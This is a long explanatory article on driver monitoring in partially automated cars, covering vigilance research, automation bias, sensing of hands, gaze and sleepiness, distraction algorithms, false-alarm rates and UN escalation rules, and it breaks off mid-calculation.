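# Monitoring the people who supervise automated systems: driver monitoring in cars and its military counterparts

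## Why the people who supervise automation are watched

Operator monitoring means measuring a person's state while they supervise an automated system. This person, the operator, watches the system and steps in when it goes wrong. In a car, the operator is the driver, and many new cars have a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to judge whether the driver is attentive, awake and able to take over. Military researchers have worked on similar measurements for pilots and for crews who oversee drones and weapons.

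A driver on a motorway switches on a feature that steers the car and holds its speed, and for an hour the car makes no mistake. Then the lane markings divide at an exit, the car follows the wrong line towards a barrier, and the driver has a few seconds to notice and turn the wheel. The safety of the journey depends on how often the steering makes this error, which engineers can count, and on how often drivers catch it, which has to be measured separately.

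### What the driver still has to do

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe it as a process in which a person gives a computer commands and receives feedback at intervals, while the computer runs the task itself. The description fits the work of operators in a power station control room, missile planners and drivers of cars that steer themselves.

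How much supervision a car needs depends on how much of the driving it does. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. The last column of the table lists what a monitor would have to establish at each level.

| Level | What the car does | What the driver must do | What a monitor would have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drive | That the driver is awake and watching the road |
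| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest and supervise the assistance | The same, without using the part of the driving that the car now does |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road throughout and correct the car without being prompted | That the driver is watching and would notice an error |
| 3, conditional automation | Drives itself in set conditions | Take over on request | That the driver, who may be reading or watching a film, could take over soon |
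| 4, high automation | Drives itself in set conditions and can stop safely unaided | Nothing while the system drives | That a driver who chooses to take over is fit to do so |
| 5, full automation | Drives itself everywhere | Nothing | Nothing |

Level 2 demands the most attention from the driver, because the car may fail without warning and the driver has to notice the failure without help. At Level 3 the driver is allowed to look away, so a camera that only checks for eyes on the road would measure the wrong thing.

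Automation also makes it harder to judge a driver's alertness from how the car moves. In a car without assistance, a sleepy driver tends to drift within the lane, and software can infer sleepiness from the steering. When the car keeps itself in the lane, it holds the same line whether the driver is awake or asleep. Speed is also little evidence of the driver's state when cruise control sets it. The monitor therefore has to observe the driver directly.

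### The vigilance decrement

The study of people who watch for rare events began with wartime radar. British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay searched their screens for German submarines, and they missed more of them the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the alertness of tank crews, recounts that these aircrews were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

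Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a pointer that moved around a blank white face, one step each second. Roughly every two minutes the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the observer had to report the jump. In the results he published in 1948, accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour watch. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, it was typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

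*Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, by Shalev, reports that a half-hour break fully restored performance and that a telephone call in the middle of the watch sharply improved it. The caller told the observer to try harder, but the interruption may have mattered more than the message. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of some 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that interruptions and feedback on performance reduced or removed the decrement in Mackworth's work, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. This is a problem for carmakers, because an instruction in the owner's manual to stay alert at all times is the same kind of urging.

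Researchers still dispute what exactly declines. Many analyse the problem with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity from the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the observer's internal responses to signals and to non-signals, divided by their standard deviation. The criterion is the amount of evidence the observer requires before reporting a signal. Missed signals increase if d′ falls, because signals become harder to tell from non-signals. They also increase if the criterion rises, because the observer stops reporting doubtful cases, and false alarms then fall as well. If observers make almost no false alarms to begin with, researchers cannot detect that fall and can mistake a stricter criterion for a loss of sensitivity.

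A simpler possibility is that the observer spends part of the watch asleep, looking elsewhere or daydreaming. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that the most recent analyses find robust support for such lapses and for a stricter criterion, and weaker support for a loss of sensitivity. The difference matters to designers of monitors because a camera can catch a driver who nods off or looks away, but a driver who has merely become slower to conclude that something is wrong still looks like a good driver on camera.

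Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton of Texas Tech University tested whether the same decline occurs in automated driving. In their study, *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants sat in a simulated self-driving car for 40 minutes, and their only task was to watch for hazards on the road. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly. By the end they detected 30 percent fewer than at the start, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018). They also rated the task as demanding and stressful.

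The team's follow-up experiment, with 60 licensed drivers aged about 20 on average, tried to find out why. The simulated car travelled at 60 miles per hour along a straight road in fog and passed a stopped car every two or four seconds. About one in 19 of these cars stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane, and the participant had a third of a second to see it before it vanished. Detection fell after the first ten minutes and then roughly levelled off. It was worse throughout when the cars came at the faster rate, and worse when participants could not predict which side of the road a car would be on. The researchers concluded that watching overloads people rather than boring them. If they are right, giving drivers extra tasks to relieve boredom could do harm. But their evidence is incomplete, because the decline over time was not reliably steeper in the harder conditions. DeLucia told Rice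 Magazine that the study suggests the known difficulty of monitoring over time extends to automated cars.

These simulators differ greatly from a real motorway, since a hazard appeared every 38 to 75 seconds, far more often than a production car makes a dangerous error. Cabrall et al. (2016) had found little overlap between the classic vigilance tasks and published experiments on driving. People probably miss more hazards when hazards are rare. In a laboratory task reported in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, people who saw 16 targets in each short block settled at a miss rate of about 17 percent, while people who saw only two per block were missing up to 76 percent by the end. The 76 percent figure is rough because each block had so few targets, but the two groups' miss rates moved in opposite directions.

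*Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, by Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues, tested people driving a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan on real roads, with and without Level 2 automation. Their performance on a detection task worsened more over time with the automation on. *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, by Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024), reports the same pattern. However, a detection task is a stand-in for hazards, and none of these experiments measures the share of real steering errors that a driver would miss after an hour.

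### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic statement of the general problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), written by a British psychologist who studied industrial process control. Bainbridge argued that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are an arbitrary collection, chiefly monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

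People are poorly suited to both monitoring automation and taking over from it. Monitoring for rare faults is the kind of task at which Mackworth's observers got worse over time. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and an understanding of the current state of the process, which takes time to build. Operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called to an automated plant by an alarm has to act before understanding the situation, which is likely to be unusual because the machine could not handle it. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on the paper, applies this point to drivers who must take over a self-driving car in an emergency.

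Bainbridge inferred that an automatic alarm would have to do the monitoring, and then asked who would notice a fault in the alarm. The same question applies to driver monitoring systems, which can also fail without anyone noticing.

Her argument overstates the evidence in one respect. She wrote that people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happens, but Mackworth's observers lost about a tenth of their accuracy in that time, which is a serious loss but far from a total one. More recently, *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to the picture of the operator as the weak part. It defends the variability of human performance as an asset without which few of the usual safety measures would work. On that view, a monitor that treats every departure from a standard pattern as a fault may discourage the adaptability that was the designer's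 reason for keeping a person in the system.

### Automation bias and complacency

The vigilance decrement affects people who are trying to watch, while other failures come from trust in the machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. The paper divides the resulting errors into errors of omission, in which the operator fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which the operator follows the system when it is wrong, sometimes despite clear evidence.

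The first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, fits the description of an omission error because the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky and the driver did not intervene. Commission errors can spread through a whole organisation. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, where trust in a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. They also count as automation bias the use of the Patriot air defence missile, whose crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

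Complacency is related to automation bias, and writers often confuse the two. In a 2010 review of both, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey described complacent operators as checking a machine's work less often than its reliability justifies, typically because other tasks compete for their attention. Automation bias affects the operator's decisions. For example, a radiologist who skips the scans that software has marked as clear is complacent, while one who sees a suspicious shadow on such a scan and still accepts the software's result shows automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the two overlap, that attention plays a central part in both, and that experts as well as beginners are prone to them.

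People tend to grow complacent as they come to trust a machine. Shortly before the 2016 crash, Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested Autopilot and wrote in an email that he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls. A camera could have detected that he was looking down, but it would be of little use with the radiologist who looked at the shadow and deferred to the software.

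### Five things a monitor might measure

"Paying attention" covers several conditions, and a device that detects one of them may reveal little about the rest. Five are worth separating.

*Presence* means that a person is in position to act. A seat sensor can detect it, but a driver who is present can still be asleep.

*Physical state* covers wakefulness, sobriety and health. A camera can detect signs of sleepiness by measuring how long the eyelids stay closed, but a driver who is wide awake may still be typing a message. Hemmerich and colleagues make a similar distinction in psychology between arousal, a general readiness to react that isn't directed at anything in particular, and vigilance, which they define as monitoring for rare but critical events.

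*Direction of attention* is where the person is looking or listening. In cars it is usually judged from gaze, which is where the eyes point. But a driver can face the road while thinking about an argument at work, and in experiments people have looked straight at an object without noticing it.

*Awareness* is what the person has taken in. Researchers call it situation awareness and commonly divide it into perceiving what matters, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. A driver may see brake lights ahead without realizing that the car has not detected them. Experimenters measure awareness by asking people questions about the situation during a simulated task, but Cummings and colleagues point out that the questions may disturb the task and change how people behave. Asking operators to rate their own awareness also works poorly.

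*Performance* is whether the person catches the machine's error and corrects it in time. A test on a closed track might make the car drift out of its lane and record whether the driver steers back. A driver who is fully aware of what is happening can still brake too late.

A driver can do poorly on one of the five and well on another. A driver glancing at the radio may still feel the car swerve and correct it, and Cummings and colleagues note that researchers dispute how closely situation awareness and performance are related. Performance is the measure closest to safety, but it is also the hardest to obtain in ordinary driving. If the car makes no mistake for an hour, the driver has nothing to correct, and the record contains no evidence of how the driver would have handled a mistake.

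## How a car measures a driver's hands, eyes and sleepiness

Carmakers measure the driver's hands, eyes and eyelids, which they can observe on every drive. *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring* (2021) divides driver monitoring into three steps. Sensors acquire signals, software extracts indicators such as blink rate or gaze direction, and more software uses the indicators to estimate a state such as drowsiness. Nobody can measure drowsiness or distraction directly, and researchers do not fully agree on how to define them.

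A correct measurement can therefore lead to a wrong estimate. Heart rate is an indicator of drowsiness, but it also changes abruptly when a driver brakes to avoid a crash. For this reason the survey recommends combining many indicators, including some from the vehicle and its surroundings. Few researchers had done so. Of the 56 publications the survey started from, 44 dealt with drowsiness and 20 with distraction, but only 6 took account of the road, weather or traffic.

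### Hands on the wheel

The cheapest way to check whether a driver's hands are on the wheel uses a sensor that most cars already have. Power steering responds to how hard the driver turns the wheel, so the steering column contains a short bar that twists slightly under load, and a sensor measures the twist. This gives the steering torque, which is the force on the rim multiplied by its distance from the centre of the wheel. A resting hand adds a small torque through its weight and movements. If the sensor detects no such torque for some seconds, the software registers the hands as off the wheel.

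A steering torque sensor can miss a driver's hands or detect hands that aren't there. A driver who holds the wheel lightly, with the two hands in balance, applies almost no torque and may get a hands-off warning. A weight hung on one side of the wheel produces torque without a driver. On a wheel with a radius of 18 centimetres, a one-pound weight at the three o'clock position exerts a constant torque of about 0.8 newton metres (4.4 newtons × 0.18 metres).

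*Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024), the test protocol of the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), checks for this trick. The tester straps an ankle weight to one side of the wheel, holds a foam block the size of a smartphone in both hands, and waits up to 15 seconds for an alert. If the weight switches the automation off, the tester moves or lightens it. The weight has to be light because the car also uses a large torque on the wheel to detect that the driver wants to take over.

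Even when the torque comes from a real hand, it shows only that the hand is touching the wheel. The weight of a sleeping driver's hand can produce torque, and a driver can hold the wheel with one hand while typing with the other.

Capacitive sensing detects the hand without needing any force. Electrodes under the covering of the rim act as one plate of a capacitor, a device that stores electric charge, and the hand acts as the other because the human body conducts electricity. For two flat plates the capacitance is

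C = εA/d

where A is the area of the plates that face each other, d is the gap between them and ε depends on the material in the gap. When a hand closes around the rim, A grows and d shrinks, so C rises. The sensor therefore registers a light, balanced grip that a torque sensor would miss, and with several electrodes around the rim it can distinguish one hand from two. A thick glove widens the gap and weakens the signal. A hanging weight is less likely to fool this kind of sensor, although a suitable conductive object might.

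Neither sensor helps much when a Level 2 system allows hands-free driving, because an attentive driver may not touch the wheel for miles. IIHS still wants the driver's hands to be ready to grab the wheel, and it tests whether the car detects when they are holding something, which requires a camera.

### From camera image to gaze

Carmakers mount the cabin camera where it has a clear view of the driver's face, often on the steering column or the dashboard. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) describes one above the infotainment screen. Like most such cameras, it records near-infrared light, whose wavelengths are slightly too long for the human eye to see. Small lamps light the driver's face at these wavelengths, so the camera works at night without dazzling anyone, and a filter over the lens can block most of the visible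 light from street lamps and passing cars.

The lamps also help to locate the eye by leaving small bright reflections, called glints, on its surface. The head-worn eye trackers described in *A Review of Driver Gaze Estimation and Application in Gaze Behavior Understanding* (2023) also use glints. When the eye turns, the pupil moves much farther in the image than the glint does, so the distance between them indicates how far the eye has turned.

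Suppose a driver keeps their head up and glances down at a phone in their lap. The software first has to find the driver's face in each image, using a neural network trained on many pictures of faces to draw a box around the head. If the driver has leaned out of view or hung something over the camera, the network has no face to find and the later steps cannot run. IIHS tests this case by covering the camera with foil and the driver's face with cheesecloth.

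The software then estimates head pose. It locates points such as the corners of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the edges of the mouth, and rotates a three-dimensional model of a head until its points line up with those in the image. This gives three angles, which measure how far the head has turned to the side, nodded and tilted. For the driver with the phone, all three are close to zero, so a system that measured only head pose would record a driver facing the road.

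The car then locates the upper and lower eyelids, the iris and the pupil. The gap between the lids shows how far the eye is open, which the car needs to judge sleepiness. It uses the position of the pupil to estimate where the driver is looking.

There are two main ways to estimate gaze direction from an image of the eye. A model-based method treats the eyeball as a sphere and calculates the line from its centre through the pupil. An appearance-based method trains a neural network on pictures of eyes labelled with where the person was looking. The most sensitive part of the retina lies slightly off the eye's central axis, so people look along a line that differs by several degrees from the direction in which the eyeball points. Both methods have to account for this difference, which varies from person to person, and an estimate improves if the system can learn it for each driver.

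Finally, the software extends the gaze line from the eye into a three-dimensional map of the cabin and checks which zone it hits, such as the windscreen, a mirror, the instrument panel or the driver's lap. Research systems have used between 6 and 18 zones. In the example, the line ends in the lap, and the car can start counting the time until the driver's gaze returns to the windscreen.

IIHS tests head and eye tracking separately because a car may be able to follow only one of them. In one test, the driver lowers their head and looks at the centre of the steering wheel. In the other, the driver looks at the same spot with their head still facing forward, so a car that relies on head pose alone will fail.

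### How accurate gaze estimates are

Manufacturers publish little about how their monitors work, as Lee, Moeckli and colleagues found when they tried to compare production systems for *Distraction Detection and Mitigation Through Driver Feedback* (2013). Most figures for gaze error therefore come from research equipment. The best recent measurement on a real road is in *From Laboratory to Road* (Engel and Flohr, 2026), which used an eye tracker built into a pair of glasses. While driving, the participant looked at another vehicle's licence plate and said aloud which vehicle it was. Engel and Flohr then measured the angle between the direction of the plate and the gaze direction the glasses recorded.

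Across 41 such scenes, the average error was 4.58 degrees. Most of it was a constant offset related to how the glasses sat on the driver's face. Estimating this offset from indoor recordings and subtracting it cut the average error to 1.10 degrees and reduced the error in every scene. But the offset changed between sessions, so a single calibration would not last. The study also had only one driver, and measuring the eyes with a cabin camera is harder because the camera is further away.

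The error in locating the driver's gaze is the distance to the object multiplied by the tangent of the angular error. At 50 metres, an error of 4.58 degrees is 4.0 metres, which is wider than a typical motorway lane, and an error of 1.10 degrees is just under a metre. At the 70 centimetres between a driver and the dashboard, the larger angular error is less than 6 centimetres. So even the uncorrected estimate can distinguish a driver looking at the windscreen from one looking at a phone in their lap, but it cannot show whether the driver is looking at the braking car ahead or the one beside it.

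Glasses make gaze estimates less accurate. *Evaluation of Appearance-Based Methods and Implications for Gaze-Based Applications* (2019) compared three methods, each calibrated to the individual, on people sitting 50 to 75 centimetres from the camera. An appearance-based method had an error of 2.8 degrees for people without glasses and 4.5 degrees for people with them. A commercial infrared tracker had an error of 1.0 degrees without glasses and 1.4 degrees with them. Only four participants wore glasses, but the differences were statistically significant. The infrared light probably helped by filtering out most of the reflections on the lenses.

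Sunglasses are a harder case because they can hide the eye completely. Many tinted lenses let through near-infrared light, so the camera can see the eye even when a passenger can't, but others block it. One remedy, which *Gaze Preserving CycleGANs for Eyeglass Removal & Persistent Gaze Estimation* (2020) mentions for drivers with glasses, is to use head pose instead. The car then misses glances that the driver makes with the eyes alone.

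Darkness affects these cameras less than ordinary ones because the car has its own lamps to light the driver. Changing light causes more trouble. In indoor tests by Engel and Flohr, changes in brightness increased the scatter of the gaze estimates by roughly 40 to 50 percent. *Driver Gaze Region Estimation Without Using Eye Movement* (2015) also lists glare, vibration and squinting, which covers part of the pupil, as problems. Low sun can cause glare and squinting at the same time.

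Errors also grow when the driver looks to the side. Engel and Flohr found that the typical sideways bias rose from about 0.22 degrees near the centre of the view to 0.74 degrees in its outer part. A large head turn is worse for a cabin camera because the nose can hide one eye. Some of these turns are good driving, such as a shoulder check before a lane change, and Subaru's system suspends its distraction warnings while the turn signal is on.

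Differences between faces are the least well documented of these problems. Cox and colleagues list differences in appearance, both between drivers and in the same driver from day to day, as a cause of false alerts, but they give no error rates for different kinds of face. Software that uses one standard width for all open eyes, for example, may classify a naturally narrow eye as half closed. A system can reduce this error by measuring each driver's normal eye opening at the start of a trip, provided the driver is awake at the time.

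The IIHS ratings are of little use for judging how well a system works in any of these conditions. IIHS testers drive in daylight, wear no sunglasses when testing eye tracking, and drive towards the sun only when it is at least 15 degrees above the horizon. These rules make the tests repeatable, but a car that passes may still lose track of a driver's eyes when the driver is wearing sunglasses and the sun is low.

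### Sleepiness and PERCLOS

The usual camera measure of sleepiness is PERCLOS, short for "percentage of eyelid closure". Walter Wierwille and his colleagues at Virginia Tech developed it in the early 1990s in experiments with sleepy people in a driving simulator. In its most common form it counts the eye as closed when the lid covers at least 80 percent of the pupil:

PERCLOS = (time with the eyes at least 80 percent closed ÷ length of the time window) × 100

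A camera that records 30 images a second takes 1,800 in a minute. If the eyes are at least 80 percent closed in 270 of those images, PERCLOS for that minute is 15 percent. Ordinary blinks add little because each one closes the eyes for only a fraction of a second. The measure rises when the lids droop slowly and stay down.

In 1998 David Dinges and Richard Grace reported that PERCLOS tracked the lapses of sleep-deprived people on a reaction-time test, in which they pressed a button as soon as a signal appeared. PERCLOS became the standard measure because of that result. The result is good evidence that PERCLOS reflects a real loss of alertness, but a laboratory test without any driving can't establish how early a warning would come on the road.

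A warning based on PERCLOS will probably be late, because PERCLOS rises only when the eyes are already closing. If a car warns at 15 percent over one minute, the driver's eyes have been shut for 9 seconds, and at 110 kilometres per hour the car covers 275 metres in that time. Averaging over a minute adds further delay. A driver who has been wide awake and then closes both eyes completely must keep them closed for 9 seconds before the average reaches 15 percent. With a 10-second window, the average reaches 15 percent after only 1.5 seconds, but a few long blinks could then set off the warning.

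Designers therefore combine PERCLOS with signs that change faster. *A Review and Analysis of Eye-Gaze Estimation Systems, Algorithms and Performance Evaluation* (2017) describes a system that uses six inputs, which are PERCLOS, eye-closure duration, blink frequency, nodding frequency, face position and a fixed stare. Subaru's warnings depend on both the percentage of time that the eyes are closed and the length of the closures, so a single long closure can trigger an alarm before the percentage has risen.

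Looking down and being sleepy can also look alike on camera. The upper eyelid lowers as the eye looks down, so a driver reading a phone in their lap can appear to be falling asleep. If the car confuses the two, it will still warn a driver who needs a warning, but the advice to take a break will make no sense to them.

### AttenD and the two-second buffer

Once the car has assigned the driver's gaze to a zone at each moment, it needs a rule to decide when the driver has looked away too much. The simplest rule limits how long a single glance away can last, and that limit is partly a legal question. But drivers who use a phone tend to look back and forth between it and the road, so this rule misses a long series of short glances.

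AttenD, an algorithm developed by Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström of the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute, detects distraction from where a driver looks. Kircher, Ahlstrom and Kircher describe it in *Comparison of Two Eye-Gaze Based Real-Time Driver Distraction Detection Algorithms*. The algorithm keeps a store of time, called the attention buffer, which holds at most 2.0 seconds. The buffer drains while the driver looks away from the part of the view that matters for driving, and refills while the driver looks at it. If the buffer reaches zero, the algorithm classifies the driver as distracted.

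The relevant part of the view is a circle 90 degrees across, limited to what the driver sees through the windows and excluding the mirrors. Because a driver has to check the mirrors and speedometer, the buffer starts to drain only after the driver has looked at one of them for one second. When the driver looks back at the road, the buffer starts to refill after 0.1 seconds, to allow time for the eyes and mind to readjust.

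Here is how the buffer changes when a driver looks at a phone for 1.2 seconds, at the road for half a second, and then at the phone for another 1.2 seconds. The example assumes that the buffer refills as fast as it drains.

| Time (seconds) | Where the driver looks | What the buffer does | Buffer at the end (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Road | Full | 2.0 |
| 0 to 1.2 | Phone | Drains | 0.8 |
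| 1.2 to 1.3 | Road | Waits | 0.8 |
| 1.3 to 1.7 | Road | Refills | 1.2 |
| 1.7 to 2.9 | Phone | Drains | 0.0 |

Neither glance alone would exceed a two-second limit, but together they empty the buffer because the driver has spent 2.4 of the last 2.9 seconds looking at the phone.

After a 1.2-second glance, the buffer needs only 1.3 seconds of looking at the road to refill, so a driver who keeps to this rhythm will never trigger a warning, despite looking at the phone 48 percent of the time. A competing rule, which allows a total of two seconds looking away in the last six, would catch this driver during the second glance.

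Even when the buffer is empty, AttenD gives no warning below 50 kilometres per hour or while the driver is braking, steering sharply or using the turn signal. If the cameras cannot track the driver's eyes, it switches to a cruder version based on where the nose points.

The developers tested AttenD in a Saab with two cameras and a seat that vibrated as a warning. Seven people drove it for about ten days with the warnings off and then for three weeks with them on. They covered an average of 4,350 kilometres and set off an average of 564 warnings each, or about one every 8 kilometres, with very large differences between drivers. The researchers had excluded people with glasses, beards or heavy mascara, so the participants were easy for the cameras to track. Drivers did not look back at the road any faster with the warnings on than off, but seven people are too few for a firm conclusion.

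Kircher and colleagues compared AttenD with an older measure, percent road centre, which is the share of gaze that falls within 8 degrees of the direction in which the driver looks most often. It was about 70 percent when AttenD rated drivers fully attentive, and it was lowest at about the moment the buffer ran out. Agreement between two measures of gaze doesn't prove that either one detects distraction, and the researchers say no accepted standard exists to check them against.

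Percent road centre has the practical advantage that a constant offset in the gaze estimates, like the one Engel and Flohr found, does not affect it. Its circle is centred on the driver's own most frequent gaze direction, so the offset moves the circle and the gaze estimates together. AttenD uses fixed zones, so it can tolerate the offset only when the driver is not looking near the edge of a zone.

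Lee and colleagues ran a stricter test for NHTSA, the American road safety agency, with 32 people in a moving simulator. The drivers did three kinds of task on city streets, a motorway and country roads. In one, they turned to the back seat and followed an animated bug on a screen with a finger. In another, they searched a display beside the steering wheel for an arrow pointing in a particular direction. In the third, they used a telephone menu with flight information, which required thought but no looking. The researchers then ran four algorithms on the same eye-tracking data.

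All four algorithms detected drivers who had turned to the back seat, but distraction during the arrows task was harder to detect. NHTSA's *Distraction Detection Algorithm Evaluation* (2013) reports that AttenD caught most of the distraction in the arrows task, but even at its best setting it also flagged at least 40 percent of the cases without distraction. The most complex algorithm, which combined the share of gaze on the road centre with long glances away, did clearly better. These results depend on working sensors, and the team had to replace five recruits because the eye tracker produced bad data.

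AttenD in its basic form gives false alarms partly because it ignores the traffic. *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance* (2024) classes it as a method that takes account of the driver but not the scene. Looking away for two seconds is more dangerous behind a braking lorry than on an empty road, and a driver who stares straight ahead at a junction is being careless. *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research* proposes starting from what the driver needs to know, such as whether anyone is coming along the main road, and counting the driver as attentive if they have looked in each relevant direction often enough.

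*Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm* describes AttenD's successor, which attempts to put this into practice by giving each relevant direction its own buffer and changing the set of buffers with the situation. At a slip road, for instance, the driver has to keep the buffers for the mirrors and the side window filled as well as the one for the road ahead. This requires the car to have a good map and detect other vehicles reliably. If it fails to register a side road, it will not require the driver to look there, even though the driver is supposed to catch this kind of failure.

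### Detecting a wandering mind

A driver who looks at the road while planning a difficult conversation never empties the buffer. Researchers try to detect this mental distraction from its effects on the eyes. People who are deep in thought make fewer rapid eye movements, look more at the middle of the road and less towards the edges of the scene, and check their mirrors and instruments less often.

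Trent Victor, a Swedish researcher, proposed a rule with two limits for percent road centre. A value below 58 percent over a minute means the driver is looking away too much. Above 92 percent, the driver is staring, and the system treats this as a sign that their mind is elsewhere. The upper limit is hard to set. Kircher and colleagues mention a simulator study in which undistracted driving produced values above 90 percent.

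In the NHTSA test, only the most complex algorithm was designed to detect mental distraction. When drivers used a telephone menu, it detected their distraction at a rate well above chance, but imprecisely. Lee and colleagues noted at the time that no production car distinguished mental from visual distraction.

More recent methods use subtler patterns. *Temporal Dashboard Gaze Variance (TDGV) Changes for Measuring Cognitive Distraction While Driving* (2022) uses the timing of glances at the dashboard, on the premise that an attentive driver checks the instruments in a fairly regular rhythm, which a demanding task disturbs. The researchers tested the method on the road and in a simulator, with a listening task as the distraction. Uccello et al. (2026), in *Driver Visual-Cognitive Distraction Monitoring*, combine eye tracking and vehicle data in a single index to try to detect distraction before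 the driver is fully distracted.

Both approaches become harder to use when the car drives itself. The dashboard method was developed for manual driving, and drivers have less reason to keep checking their speed when the car holds it. An index that relies on steering or speed also loses part of its input. In the experiments, researchers know when the distracting task begins and ends, but in a car nothing marks when daydreaming starts, so there is little to train or check a detector against.

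Thinking hard about something else affects the eyes, pupils and brain in nearly the same way as thinking hard about the traffic. A detector of mental effort might therefore warn a driver who is working out a confusing junction, when an interruption would do the most harm.

### Why a good detector can give mostly false alarms

Drivers are dangerously inattentive for only a small part of most drives, so even an accurate monitor can give many false alerts. Suppose, for illustration, that an hour is divided into 360 ten-second windows and the driver is dangerously inattentive in 2 percent of them, or 7.2 windows. A monitor that detects 90 percent of these gives about 6.5 correct alerts. If it also wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 352.8 windows, it adds about 7.1 false alerts, so slightly more than half of its alerts are false.

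In general, if p is the share of windows with inattention, s the share of those that the monitor detects, and f the share of harmless windows that it flags, then

share of alerts that are correct = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

With the numbers above, the share of alerts that are correct is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.0196), or 48 percent. To raise it to 90 percent at the same detection rate, the designers would have to reduce f from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent. Raising s would not be enough, because even a monitor that caught every inattentive window would give about as many false alerts as correct ones.

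A designer could also require two suspicious windows in a row. If false alarms were independent, the chance of two in succession would be 0.02 × 0.02, and the driver would get one false alert in about seven hours. In practice false alerts would be more frequent, because the low sun or slipped sunglasses that disrupt one window usually disrupt the next. The rule also delays the alert by ten seconds, which is far too long for a driver who has looked down at a phone.

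The survey of Subaru owners by Cox and colleagues fits this pattern. They cite a large study of everyday driving that found visible drowsiness in less than 2 percent of sampled periods and visible distraction in nearly 52 percent. Because drowsiness is so much rarer, the formula predicts that false alarms should be a bigger problem for drowsiness warnings. Of the owners who had received a drowsiness alert in the previous 30 days, 81 percent said they had got one when they were not drowsy, and 12 percent said they had got one when they were about to fall asleep. Distraction alerts did better, with only 12 percent of drivers saying they were never distracted when one came.

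These are drivers' own judgements, from the 1.7 percent of invited owners who completed the survey, and some are probably mistaken. Cox and colleagues asked drivers what they had been doing when an alert seemed wrong, and 37 percent said they had been adjusting or looking at the navigation, radio or climate controls, which is what the system is meant to catch. Sleepy people also judge their own sleepiness poorly, so some of the drowsiness alerts that drivers rejected may have been correct.

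## From measurement to warning: thresholds, escalation and the rules

Detecting a driver's closing eyelids protects people only if the car acts on the detection, so carmakers program a sequence of responses, called escalation. The car first warns the driver. If the driver does not react, it gives stronger warnings, and eventually makes a controlled stop and disables the automated feature. Regulators and rating organisations limit how late each step may come.

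### One escalation, second by second

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), contains a full timetable for Level 2 cars. UNECE hosts the forum where governments agree technical rules for vehicles. The regulation entered into force on 22 September 2024 and works through type approval, in which a national authority checks a new model before the manufacturer may sell it.

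Suppose a car is steering itself and holding a speed of 110 kilometres per hour on a motorway. The driver keeps both hands on the wheel, looks down at a phone and does not look up again. The table gives the latest moment at which the car may take each step.

| Seconds since the driver looked down | What the car must have done | Distance covered (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Asked the driver to look at the road | 153 |
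| 8 | Repeated the request more intensely, with a sound or vibration | 244 |
| 13 | Told the driver to take over the steering at once | 397 |
| 18 | Begun a controlled stop | 550 |

The request at five seconds must combine a visual message with a sound or vibration, unless the car can establish that the driver has seen the message. A driver who is reading a phone will probably miss a symbol on the instrument panel. Looking up satisfies the first two requests, but the alert at 13 seconds ends only when the driver steers without assistance. A manufacturer may skip steps or take them sooner.

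The stop itself would take another 15 seconds and 233 metres if the car braked gently, at 2 metres per second squared, and the car would come to rest almost 800 metres from where the driver looked down. A car that can propose lane changes must also be able to move to a slower lane or the emergency lane during a motorway stop, where this is possible and safe. If the car begins a second such stop on the same drive, the driver must lose the feature until the car is next started.

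The older UN rule for assisted steering, Regulation 79, was much more lenient. Mütze (2024), in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, explains that it only required the car to check for hands on the wheel. If it detected no hands, the car had to show a warning after 15 seconds and add a sound after 30. After a minute, in which a car at 120 kilometres per hour covers two kilometres, the system switched itself off, leaving nobody steering if the driver had fallen asleep.

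### Where to set the threshold

An early warning interrupts drivers who are in no danger, and a late one may come after the crash. Suppose the driver with the phone is two seconds, or 61 metres, behind another car. At the moment the driver looks down, the car in front brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the driver's own car fails to respond. The gap closes after

t = √(2 × 61 ÷ 6) ≈ 4.5 seconds

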